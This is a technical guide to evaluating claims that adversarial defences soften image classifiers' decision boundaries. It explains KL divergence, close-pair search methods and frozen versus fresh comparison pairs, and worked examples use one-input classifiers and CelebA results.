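# How to measure whether a classifier's decision boundary has softened

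## What it means for a decision boundary to be soft

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a probability for each class and output the most probable one. The decision boundary between "cat" and "dog" consists of the inputs for which those two classes are equally probable. The boundary is soft if the probabilities change gradually across it, so that pictures near it get intermediate values. It is hard if a tiny change to a picture takes the output from near-certainty of one class to near-certainty of the other.

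Softness matters mostly in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the classifier's output. Some researchers who build defences against them claim that their training softens the boundary. That claim can refer to where the boundary lies, how steeply the probabilities change across it, or whether the probabilities near it are right. A defence can change any one of these without changing the other two.

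### From picture to probability

The last layer of a neural network produces one number per class, the logit, which may be positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*). Logits of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, z, and softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The confidence of a prediction is the probability of its top class, 0.88 in this example.

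Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so it changes no label, as Mattei and Loureiro point out. It does change the probabilities. Logits of 30 and 10 still give "cat", but with a confidence of about 0.999999998. A classifier's labels therefore don't determine its confidence.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between two classes as the set of inputs at which their logits, and therefore their probabilities, are equal. With more than two classes, the two tied logits must also be the highest, because a tie between lower-ranked classes doesn't change the predicted label. In a two-class problem, the confidence exactly on the boundary is 0.5 for every classifier, hard or soft. Softness therefore depends on the confidence a short distance from the boundary, and whoever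 measures it has to specify that distance.

### Adversarial examples and defences

An attacker constructs an adversarial example by searching for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary, and this change is usually very small. Paiton and colleagues took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and searched around each one for the perpendicular directions in which the boundary was nearest. For a network with ordinary training, the changes needed to cross the boundary became visible only beyond the fiftieth direction.

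A borderline input is one near the decision boundary of the classifier under test. It may still look to a person like an ordinary frog. An ambiguous image is one whose class people disagree about. An image can be both borderline and ambiguous, but low confidence that would be sensible on an ambiguous image is a fault when the image is clearly a frog.

A defence is any change to a classifier, or to the processing around it, that aims to stop small alterations to the input from changing the output. The leading defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to handle them. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the test images and made it less curved. Curvature here describes the boundary's shape as a surface in the space of images, not how fast the probabilities change as an input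 crosses it, so even a perfectly flat boundary can be completely hard.

### Comparing two outputs

Evidence for softening usually comes from close pairs: two images within a small stated distance of each other, chosen to make the classifier's outputs differ. One can ask whether the two labels differ, in which case the pair flips. One can also ask how far apart the probabilities are, and the usual measure for that is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q over the same classes, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives it as

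KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence between two lists of class probabilities, p and q, is the sum over classes of p × log(p/q). It is zero when the lists are identical and has no upper limit, since it is infinite if q is zero for a class where p is not. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The pair KL is the KL divergence between one classifier's outputs on the two images of a pair.

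*Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) explains KL divergence through likelihood. Suppose labels are drawn at random from p, but an observer believes they come from q. On (geometric) average, a label is then less probable under q than under p by a factor of e raised to the KL divergence. At 0.02 nats the factor is 1.02, and the observer could see many labels without noticing the mistake. At 1.52 nats the factor is about 4.6, and a handful of labels would reveal the mistake.

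### A classifier with one input

A minimal example is a classifier with one numeric input, x, and two classes, A and B. Let the probability of B be p = sigmoid(kx), where k is a positive constant. At x = 0, the logit difference kx is zero and p is 0.5, so the boundary is at x = 0 for every k. The constant k controls the steepness of p, which has a slope of k/4 at the boundary.

For the close pair x = −0.1 and x = +0.1, the classifier with k = 20 gives B a probability of 0.12 on the left and 0.88 on the right. When two points are evenly spaced about the boundary, the pair KL is the gap between their probabilities times the size of the logit difference at either point, which here is 0.76 × 2 = 1.52 nats. With k = 2, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55, and the pair KL is 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 nats.

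The table compares these two classifiers with two variants. One has steepness k = 20, but its boundary is at x = 0.2. The other has an extra cubic term in the logit that is negligible near zero and large farther out.

| Probability of class B | At x = −0.1 | At x = +0.1 | Pair flips | Pair KL (nats) | Confidence at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(20x) | 0.12 | 0.88 | yes | 1.52 | above 0.999 |
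| sigmoid(2x) | 0.45 | 0.55 | yes | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| sigmoid(20(x − 0.2)) | 0.002 | 0.12 | no | 0.11 | above 0.999 |
| sigmoid(2x + 18x³) | 0.45 | 0.55 | yes | 0.02 | above 0.999 |

Reducing k from 20 to 2 softens the boundary greatly, but the label flips between the two images in both cases, so label changes alone would miss the softening. The pair KL detects it, but only if the distance between the images is held fixed. At x = −0.01 and x = +0.01, the steep classifier also gives 0.45 and 0.55, with a pair KL of 0.02. Any boundary of this kind looks soft if the images are close enough together, so a pair KL means little without the distance between them.

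Lowering k from 20 to 2 reduces confidence everywhere, even on inputs that were never ambiguous. The last column shows this at x = 1, far from the boundary, where confidence falls from nearly 1 to 0.88. The change is equivalent to dividing every logit by ten, a form of temperature scaling that anyone can apply to a finished classifier without further training. A useful softening has to be local to the boundary, as in the cubic variant, which matches k = 2 on the close pair and k = 20 at x = 1.

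The shifted classifier's boundary is exactly as hard as the original's, but it no longer runs between the two inputs, so they now get the same label and the pair KL drops from 1.52 to 0.11. (KL divergence is not symmetric; from the right-hand input to the left-hand one, it is 0.35.) An evaluator who kept the old pair and looked only at label flips and pair KL would report that the boundary had softened when it had only moved.

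### Why training makes boundaries hard

A boundary hardens because the training loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more certain about examples it already labels correctly, which has little to do with evidence about borderline inputs. Suppose the training data for the one-input classifier are an A at x = −1 and a B at x = +1. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is ln(1 + e^(−k)) for each of these points. The loss is 0.127 at k = 2 and about two billionths at k = 20. Both values of k get both labels right, but the loss keeps falling as k grows and has no minimum at any finite value. Increasing k to make the classifier more certain at x = 1 also raises the probability of B at x = 0.1, to 0.88 at k = 20 and higher beyond that, even though the data contain nothing about x = 0.1.

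*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this for linear classifiers on data that a straight boundary can separate without error. As training continues, the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while their direction settles. Because only the direction determines the labels, the boundary settles too, as far as possible from the nearest training points, but it keeps getting steeper. The proof extends to deep networks only in a restricted setting, but *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how they too can keep lowering the loss by raising their confidence once they classify almost all their training images correctly.

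### Whether the probabilities are right

The share of inputs at x = 0.1 that belong to class B determines whether 0.55 or 0.88 is the better output there. If the share is 88%, the steep classifier's 0.88 is correct and softening has introduced an error. If the share is 55%, softening has corrected an error.

The standard test is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In Guo and colleagues' example, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The definition groups all predictions with the same confidence, wherever their inputs lie. An ordinary test set may contain few borderline images, so a classifier can be well calibrated on the whole set but badly calibrated near its boundary.

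Much of the appeal of softening rests on the belief that undefended networks are overconfident, which is no longer true of all of them. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, while the confidence of a much older five-layer design closely matched its accuracy. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found newer image models underconfident on ImageNet, a large benchmark of web photographs. ConvNeXt was correct on 86.2% of images, with an average gap of 9.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy; an earlier model, the Vision Transformer, was less accurate at 81.8% but had a gap of only 3.8 points. These averages over whole test sets don't show what happens near the boundary. Still, a defence that lowers confidence on all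 inputs would probably make the probabilities of a model like ConvNeXt less accurate.

### Where the idea came from

Talk of softening in this setting goes back to *The Robust Manifold Defense* by Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), first released in 2017. In the 2017 version, they criticized classifiers for giving ambiguous images probabilities close to 0 or 1 and for changing their outputs abruptly between nearby images. They proposed softening the boundary through training.

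The method relies on a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. An attack searches for two lists that produce nearly identical images but very different classifier outputs. Training then adjusts the classifier to reduce the difference between its outputs on those pairs, while a second term in the objective keeps it accurate on the ordinary training images.

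In the one-input example, a penalty on the difference between the two outputs falls when the boundary becomes less steep or when it moves out from between the pair, so training with the penalty might soften the boundary or only move it. The second term discourages the classifier from reducing the penalty by lowering its confidence everywhere, at least on images that resemble the training set. Neither term specifies how uncertain the classifier should be on a borderline face.

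The 2019 version reports that a classifier of gender in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, "has softened its decision boundary", based on fewer flips and a drop in pair KL from 2.47 to 0.08. It also refers to "natural uncertainty around decision boundaries", which is a larger claim. The 2017 version included a reasonable person's judgement in its definition of an adversarial pair, but flips and pair KL only compare a classifier's outputs with each other. Jalal and colleagues observe that the images from their attack tend to mix features of both classes, such as facial hair, which gives some reason to think that doubt about them is appropriate. People would need to look at the faces to judge how much doubt is appropriate.

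An evaluator who meets a claim of this kind has these questions to answer, in this order:

1. Which inputs lie near the boundary of the classifier under test, and how does one find them?
2. On those inputs, how often do labels change, how large is the pair KL, and how far does confidence shift?
3. What do the figures from before and after the defence support, given how the researchers obtained them?
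4. Could the outputs have softened without any gain in robustness?
5. Do people share the classifier's new uncertainty?
6. How far do the middling probabilities extend on either side of the boundary?
7. Does the confidence stay informative when an attacker is trying to distort it?
8. How much of the case for the defence can a softer boundary carry?

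## Finding inputs that lie near the boundary

A flip fraction, pair KL or confidence shift describes only the inputs used to compute it. Most ordinary test photographs get a confident label whether the boundary is hard or soft, so an evaluator has to search for borderline inputs. The search method affects how far apart the two images of a pair can be, whether they look natural, and which part of the boundary they come from. Correct evaluations of the same classifier can therefore produce very different pair KLs if they use different searches.

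### The overpowered attack

Jalal and colleagues used a generator, G, the part of a generative model that produces images, to search for pairs of faces. They trained G on the first 160,000 photographs in CelebA. It turns a latent code z, a list of 128 numbers, into a 64 × 64-pixel colour picture. The set of all pictures G can produce is its range. A program can explore the range by adjusting those 128 numbers instead of a picture's 12,288 colour values.

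The search adjusts two codes, z and z′, at once. C(G(z)) stands for the classifier's list of probabilities on the first picture, and C(G(z′)) for its list on the second. The aim is to

maximise ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² while keeping ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² ≤ d².

The first term is the sum of squared differences between two lists of probabilities, and the second is the sum of squared differences between two pictures. With two classes, the first term is at most 2, which it reaches when one picture gets probabilities of 1 and 0 and the other gets 0 and 1. Jalal and colleagues call the attack "overpowered" because it chooses both pictures freely, which no real attacker could do.

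Plain gradient steps would soon break the distance limit, so they add it to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as a price for exceeding the limit:

‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² + λ(‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² − d²), with λ ≤ 0.

The codes move so as to raise this total, while λ moves so as to lower it. If the pictures are too far apart, the bracket is positive and λ becomes more negative. At λ = −10, exceeding the limit by 0.2 costs 2, which cancels the largest possible gain from the classifier's outputs. Once the pictures are within the limit, λ drifts back towards zero and the codes can again pursue a difference in outputs. The whole procedure runs as follows:

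1. Start from two latent codes and generate their pictures.
2. Run both pictures through the classifier and compute the total.
3. Change both codes by a small step in the direction that raises the total.
4. Change λ in the direction that lowers it. Jalal and colleagues used much larger steps for λ than for the codes.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 10,000 rounds in the CelebA experiment, then measure the final distance and discard the pair if it is too large.

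A pair that flips is direct evidence of a nearby boundary. The probabilities change continuously along the straight line between the two pictures, so in a two-class problem the classes must be equally probable somewhere on that line. An evaluator can find that point by bisection, repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose ends get different labels. Ten rounds narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. Pairs that don't flip may lie close to the boundary or some way from it. On the undefended CelebA classifier, 57% of the valid pairs flipped.

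### Why the search stays within the generator's range

The defence that Jalal and colleagues were testing included a projection step, which replaces each input image with the nearest image that G can produce before passing it to the classifier. The triangle inequality implies that pairs of images in the range of G are enough to test such a system.

Suppose the generator G can produce a picture within a distance η of any real photograph, and an attacker can move a photograph by at most ε. Let x be the photograph, x′ the attacker's version, and G(z) and G(z′) the generator's nearest pictures to x and x′. G(z) is within η of x, and x is within ε of x′, so G(z) is within η + ε of x′. G(z′) is at least as close to x′, so G(z) and G(z′) are at most 2η + 2ε apart.

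Any attack that changes the protected system's output corresponds to a pair of inputs in the generator's range, at most 2η + 2ε apart, on which the classifier's outputs differ. The 2019 version of the training objective uses this limit. If no pair within the limit produces a large difference in output, no attack of size ε can produce one either. This guarantee depends on the true maximum difference, which 10,000 gradient steps may not reach.

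A poor generator weakens the argument. With ε = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the limit is 1.6. If η rises to 2, the limit becomes 5, although the attacker is no stronger, and a change in output between pictures that far apart is less surprising. A generator may also be unable to produce some kinds of face, so the search never reaches the boundary among those faces. In the CelebA experiment, the undefended classifier's accuracy fell from 97% on clean photographs to 84% on the generator's versions of them. This drop suggests that the generator's faces often lack details the label depends on, although some of it may come from a projection step that missed the nearest picture.

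### The distance budget

Jalal and colleagues set d² to about 2.46. Their images had 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 colour values, so the average squared difference per value is 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the typical difference is the square root of that, 0.014. The values ran from −1 to 1, so 0.014 is just under two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

A person would hardly notice a change that small if it were spread evenly over the face, but the limit applies only to the total, so the search can concentrate the change in one place. Changing a value by 0.2, a tenth of the full range, adds 0.04 to the total, so the limit allows about 20 pixels to change by that much in all three colours. On a face 64 pixels wide, 20 pixels could make a faint moustache.

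The multiplier penalizes pairs that exceed the budget but doesn't rule them out, so some end slightly over it. Jalal and colleagues counted a pair as valid if the mean distance between its pictures was below 5 × 10⁻⁴, apparently in the same squared units. By that rule, 93% of the undefended classifier's pairs were valid. The rule allows a total squared distance of 6.1, which is 2.5 times the budget, or about 1.6 times in ordinary distance.

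For the one-input classifier sigmoid(20x), the tolerance nearly doubles the pair KL even though the boundary is the same. Moving the pair from −0.1 and +0.1 to about −0.16 and +0.16, 1.6 times as far apart, raises the KL from 1.52 nats to 2.9.

A tolerance also changes which pairs enter the sample. Suppose 100 searches produce 60 pairs within the budget, of which 30 flip, and another 30 between the budget and the tolerance, of which 24 flip. The flip fraction is 50% if only pairs within the budget count, and 60% if pairs within the tolerance count too. This difference biases a before-and-after comparison if pairs for one classifier tend to end farther apart than pairs for the other. This may have happened with CelebA, where the valid share rose from 93% to 100% after the defence. An easy remedy is to record the final distance of every pair, use the budget as the cut-off, and report how the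 figures change as the cut-off loosens.

### Starting from real test images

The simplest alternative needs no generator. It takes a test photograph, computes how the classifier's loss depends on each colour value, and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. Repeating this while keeping each value within a fixed distance of the original is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

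Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* on a normally trained network that sorts images into ten classes of object. Its accuracy fell from 74.72% on the unaltered images to 0.00% after 50 steps of alteration, which changed no colour value by more than 4 on the 0–255 scale. Every image the network labelled correctly therefore had a boundary within that distance, and bisection between the original and altered versions would give an input almost exactly on it.

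These inputs have known labels, and they lie at distances that matter to a real attacker. But the alteration usually looks like faint noise, so an altered image of a frog is still clearly a frog. If a defended classifier gives that image a confidence of 0.55, its boundary is softer there, but its uncertainty is a mistake.

Results from searching over pixels may not carry over to searching over a generator's latent codes, or the reverse. Lin and colleagues attacked their networks both ways; the overpowered attack also uses latent codes. After adversarial training on pixel changes, accuracy was 38.88% under the pixel attack but only 7.23% under the latent one. After training on latent changes, it was 0.25% under the pixel attack and 27.53% under the latent one. Softness might behave differently from accuracy, but an evaluator who finds a soft boundary between generated faces has little reason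 to assume one between photographs with added noise.

To run the comparison, Lin and colleagues needed labelled pictures with known latent codes, so they built On-Manifold ImageNet (OM-ImageNet). They picked 69,480 training and 7,200 test photographs by hand from ten broad classes of ImageNet and trained a StyleGAN-family generator on the training photographs. For each photograph, they then found the code whose picture matched it best and used that picture in place of the photograph. Every picture in OM-ImageNet therefore lies exactly in the generator's range, so its η is zero, and a search can start from a picture whose label is already known.

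Reviewers of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS questioned how useful this exactness is. One objected that realistic pictures don't prove that a generator models the space of images accurately. A second asked whether the latent attack might mostly exploit strange behaviour in the generator, which a classifier shouldn't have to withstand. A third pointed out that nobody knew how the hand-picking had affected the results. The meta-reviewer found it hard to believe that the defence works but called the dataset an interesting idea. The second reviewer's question applies equally to the CelebA pairs, and the obvious first check is to look at a random sample of them.

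### Generating borderline images directly

Other methods aim for a single picture on the boundary instead of a pair around it. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. They added a penalty to the generator's loss based on the KL divergence from a uniform distribution, in which all classes are equally probable, to the output of the classifier under test. In a demonstration with two clouds of points on a plane, the weight on this penalty controlled how close the generated points came to the boundary. They designed the method to produce extra training data for a defence, and found that it depended on the diversity and accuracy of the GAN.

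A uniform output means a tie between the two classes in a two-class classifier, but with ten classes it requires all ten to tie. Suppose a digit classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.496 for each of two digits and 0.001 for each of the other eight. The picture lies on the boundary between the two digits, but its penalty is 3.4 nats, only slightly less than the 3.9 nats for a confident picture with 0.991 on one digit and 0.001 on each of the others. For a classifier with many classes, the target should be a tie between two chosen classes.

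*LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022) fitted a flat boundary between two classes to their features, the numbers that feed the classifier's last layer. It then moved an image's features at right angles to that boundary and used a separate generator to turn the result back into a picture. As the step grew, a handwritten 2 became a 3, and even people found the pictures in between hard to name. This gives an evaluator an ordered series of pictures that crosses the boundary. However, the flat boundary only approximates the classifier's own, and the conversion to a picture introduces errors, so the evaluator has to run each finished picture through the classifier again. The features are also specific to one classifier, so after a defence has retrained it, the evaluator must refit the boundary and retrain the generator.

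*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif et al., 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that finds inputs near the boundary by interpolating between classes. It starts from a StyleGAN image of one class and identifies the classifier's second most probable class. It then mixes the image's latent code, layer by layer, with that of an image from the second class, and adjusts the mixture until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities. Mimicry needs only the classifier's outputs, so uninformative gradients don't affect it.

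Weißl and colleagues score the result by boundary distance, the distance from the output to an exact tie. For probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, this distance is 0.07. With up to 15,000 classifier predictions per picture, Mimicry got closer to a tie than two older tools, Sinvad and DeepJanus, on all the image sets tested, although its advantage over one of them was not statistically significant on handwritten digits. Mimicry also stayed on the intended boundary more often. On ten ImageNet classes, the original class had dropped out of the top two in 7% of Mimicry's pictures, against 59% for Sinvad, which perturbs latent codes with random noise. DeepJanus produces close pairs, as the overpowered attack does, but by shifting control points in a vector version of the image. Weißl and colleagues could run it on digits, clothing and house numbers, but not on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because no suitable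 vector model was available for those more complex pictures.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In classifier guidance, each step also follows the gradient of a classifier's output, which steers the process. Zhao and Schwing found in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) that the usual forms of guidance push pictures away from decision boundaries. A large batch of ordinary diffusion images is therefore a poor place to look for borderline ones.

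*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the guidance target to equal probabilities for two chosen classes of handwritten digit, such as 3 and 7, which solves the problem with the uniform target. People often disagreed about the digits that its methods produced. Another variant used two classifiers and steered images so that one classifier confidently predicted 3 and the other confidently predicted 7. With an undefended and a defended classifier, this variant would find images whose label the defence had changed. It would show where the boundary had moved, but it would be a poor test of softness because it selects for high confidence in both classifiers.

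*BOOD* (2025) resembles LADDER but uses a diffusion model to generate pictures. It alters an image's features until the classifier's prediction switches, then generates a picture from the altered features to train detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) searches among many possible pictures of one subject, such as a particular corgi in different poses and places, instead of around one photograph. Its search has a similar freedom to the overpowered attack's, but it selects pictures that fool the classifier, and these may lie well past the boundary.

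Diffusion images can mislead an evaluator because they look natural. According to *NatADiff* (2025), guidance from a classifier without robust training typically yields coherent pictures that don't show the intended class, although the classifier assigns them to it. *NatADiff* proposes that this happens because the process settles in pockets of adversarial examples imperceptibly close to natural images. A clean-looking digit with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 might therefore be an obvious 3 with invisible alterations.

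Methods that search for a tie between classes also select pictures for low confidence, so low confidence on those pictures is not evidence of softness. The evaluator still has to move a fixed distance to either side of each picture, which produces a close pair. Close pairs are therefore the better main sample for a claim about softening. Perturbed photographs are a useful second sample because they don't depend on the quality of any generator.

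### Frozen and fresh pairs

To compare a classifier before and after a defence, one can use frozen pairs or fresh pairs. Frozen pairs are found against the undefended classifier and then run through the defended one. Fresh pairs come from a new search against the defended classifier.

Reusing the same frozen pairs keeps the pictures and their distances constant, so any change in output must come from the classifier. But these pairs lie around the old boundary, and the new one may be elsewhere. A new search can find fresh pairs around the new boundary, but they are different pictures, possibly at different distances, and the search may fail. One cause of failure is gradient masking, in which the gradients don't guide the search to suitable pairs even though they exist.

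The one-input classifier shows why an evaluator needs both. Before the defence, the classifier is sigmoid(20x), and the search returns the pair x = −0.1 and x = +0.1, with a pair KL of 1.52 nats. The table gives four possible outcomes for a defended classifier. A successful fresh search finds the pair 0.2 apart on either side of the new boundary, and a failed one stays near x = 1, where the output hardly changes.

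| Defended classifier | Fresh search | Frozen pair KL | Fresh pair KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(2x): softer | succeeds | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| sigmoid(20(x − 0.2)): moved, equally hard | succeeds | 0.11 | 1.52 |
| sigmoid(20x): unchanged | fails | 1.52 | near 0 |
| sigmoid(20(x − 0.2)): moved, equally hard | fails | 0.11 | near 0 |

Using only frozen pairs would make the moved boundary look softer, and using only fresh pairs would make the unchanged boundary look softer. Using both kinds makes both errors detectable. If a fresh search does worse than the frozen pairs, the search must have failed, because it could have returned the frozen pairs.

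The last row is still a problem, because both figures are low even though the boundary has not softened. Starting some of the fresh searches from the frozen codes helps, because these searches can still reach a boundary that has moved only a little. It also helps to run a different kind of search, such as Mimicry's interpolation, and then take a fixed step to either side of each picture it finds.

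Jalal and colleagues used both kinds of pair. On the defended classifier, the pair KL was 0.007 for frozen pairs and 0.08 for fresh ones, about eleven times as large. They had trained the defended classifier on pairs from a 500-step version of the same search, which is another reason to add a search not used in training. Whatever the mix of frozen and fresh pairs, the generator, distance budget, cut-off, number of steps and starting codes should be the same for both classifiers. The exception is any extra search that starts from frozen codes, and its results should go in a separate column.

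## Computing label changes, KL divergence and confidence shifts

After the search, the evaluator can run every picture in the valid pairs through the classifier to get its class probabilities. Most claims about softening are based on three summaries of those probabilities: the flip fraction, the pair KL and the confidence shift. Small choices in how they are calculated can change all three. For instance, Jalal and colleagues published average KL divergences for CelebA without stating the number of pairs, the direction of the divergence or the base of the logarithm, so another team couldn't be sure of computing the same quantity.

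### Flip fraction

For n valid pairs, the flip fraction is

flip fraction = (1/n) Σ 1[label of G(zᵢ) ≠ label of G(zᵢ′)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The denominator leaves out searches that ended beyond the distance limit. If 93% of searches produce a valid pair and 57% of those pairs flip, only 53% of all searches found a valid flip. An evaluator should therefore report the number of searches, of valid pairs and of flips.

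Counting label changes requires a rule for exact ties between the top two classes, which are surprisingly common in low-precision arithmetic. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found that language models running in a 16-bit number format gave their two most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly equal scores in 0.15% to 6.21% of cases, depending on the model and the text. A search for inputs near the decision boundary could produce more ties. It is safer to compute the final outputs in 32-bit arithmetic and break any remaining ties the same way for both classifiers.

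*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) defines a flip differently, as an answer that changes from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, when a compressed language model replaces the original. That definition compares two models on the same input, whereas the flip fraction here compares one classifier's labels on two inputs. It also excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, which the flip fraction counts.

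A pair whose probability of "male" goes from 0.51 to 0.49 adds as much to the flip fraction as one that goes from 0.99 to 0.01. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same problem in a defence that labels many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, where a copy labelled with 51% confidence counts as much as one labelled with 99%. KL divergence and confidence shifts take the size of the change into account.

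### Pair KL

P is the classifier's output on one picture of a pair, with probabilities pᵢ, and Q is its output on the other, with probabilities qᵢ. The main figure reported is usually the mean of KL(P‖Q) over the valid pairs. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, while base-2 logarithms give it in bits. Multiplying by 0.693 converts bits to nats, so a pair KL of 2.47 bits is 1.71 nats.

The scale of the pair KL is easiest to understand from a symmetric flip. If a two-class classifier gives one picture probabilities of p and 1 − p and the other 1 − p and p, the pair KL is (2p − 1) ln(p / (1 − p)).

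| Probabilities on one picture | Probabilities on the other | Change in probability | Pair KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.70, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.76 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.65 |

For small changes, the pair KL grows with the square of the change in probability. A change of 0.20 produces four times the KL of a change of 0.10, so a fourfold drop in pair KL may mean only that the probabilities now differ by half as much.

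A symmetric flip has the same KL divergence in both directions, but most pairs don't. Suppose one picture gets probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the other gets 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence is 0.49 nats with the confident output first and 0.83 nats with the even one first. Felicio put the original model's probabilities first to measure how much compression had disturbed that model's decisions. For the same reason, the test photograph's probabilities go first when an attack starts from one. In a free search over pairs, neither picture is the original, so it makes sense to average the two directions, which gives 0.66 nats here.

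Probabilities near zero cause the most trouble, because a computer may round a very small qᵢ to exactly zero and return an infinite KL. Many programs avoid this by raising any smaller value to a floor, such as 10⁻⁷, but the floor then determines the result for the most extreme pairs. If the logit difference goes from +40 on one picture to −40 on the other, the true pair KL is 40 nats, but a floor of 10⁻⁷ reduces it to 16. In a sample of 100 pairs, this pair would add 0.40 to the mean without the floor and 0.16 with it. Computing ln pᵢ directly from the logits, as the logit of class i minus the logarithm of Σ e^logit, avoids infinite values without needing a floor.

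Total variation is useful alongside KL. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities. With two classes, this is the size of the change in either class's probability. Total variation runs from 0 to 1, is the same whichever list comes first and involves no logarithms. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models with their originals. The share of predictions that changed was close to the mean total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, whereas the number of changes per unit of √KL varied fourfold across models and texts.

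That near-equality won't hold for close pairs, which a search has placed on either side of the boundary. For example, the classifier sigmoid(2x) changes its label between x = −0.1 and x = +0.1 with a total variation of only 0.10. But Felicio's explanation for the instability of KL, that a few tokens can account for much of the average, could also apply to image pairs, which is a good reason to report total variation too when comparing results from different datasets.

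### Confidence shift

The confidence shift on an input x is

shift(x) = (highest probability after the defence) − (highest probability before it).

A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is a shift of −0.35, or −35 percentage points. Both classifiers must receive the same input, so the shift is defined for frozen pairs and ordinary test images but not for fresh pairs. For fresh pairs, the evaluator can report only each classifier's confidence on its own images. The two inputs in each frozen pair are nearly identical, so it is best to average their shifts and count the pair once.

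The confidence shift can be zero even when the predicted label changes. If an image goes from 0.9 "female" to 0.9 "male", its confidence is unchanged, but the probability of the original class has dropped by 0.8. Reporting the change in that probability as well separates images whose predictions have become less confident from images whose labels have flipped. Positive and negative shifts can also cancel when averaged. If half the images gain 0.2 and half lose 0.2, the mean shift is zero and the mean absolute shift is 0.2.

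The range of possible shifts depends on the number of classes, because confidence can't fall below 0.5 with two classes or 0.1 with ten. A shift of −0.35 from 0.95 therefore takes a two-class output most of the way to a tie, while a ten-class output at 0.60 still has a clear top class.

### How small the KL can be when a label changes

A classifier can't change its label without some minimum change in its probabilities, and that minimum ties the flip fraction to the pair KL. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two highest probabilities in P, and let Q be an output with a different top class. The smallest possible KL(Q‖P) follows from three steps:

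1. Move the probabilities in a straight line from P to Q. Their divergence from P never decreases along the way, and at some point the top class of P ties with another class. It is therefore enough to find the tie with the smallest divergence.
2. Suppose the top two classes tie, each with probability q. Their terms in the divergence add up to q ln(q/p₁) + q ln(q/p₂) = 2q ln(q/√(p₁p₂)). The sum is the same as if P had given √(p₁p₂) to both classes.
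3. With that replacement, the entries of P add up to η = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂), which equals 1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)². Dividing them by η gives a proper list of probabilities, R, and KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖R) − ln η. The smallest value of KL(Q‖R) is zero, which it reaches when Q equals R.

So the least KL(Q‖P) that can change the label is

−ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²).

A tie with a class ranked lower than second would need a larger divergence, because that class's probability is further from p₁. *Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) proves the same bound with Lagrange multipliers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2018) had proved a version for Rényi divergence, a family of measures with KL divergence as a limiting case. Both papers use such bounds to certify classifiers that add random noise to their inputs,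 by showing that an attack below a certain size can't move the output far enough to change the label.

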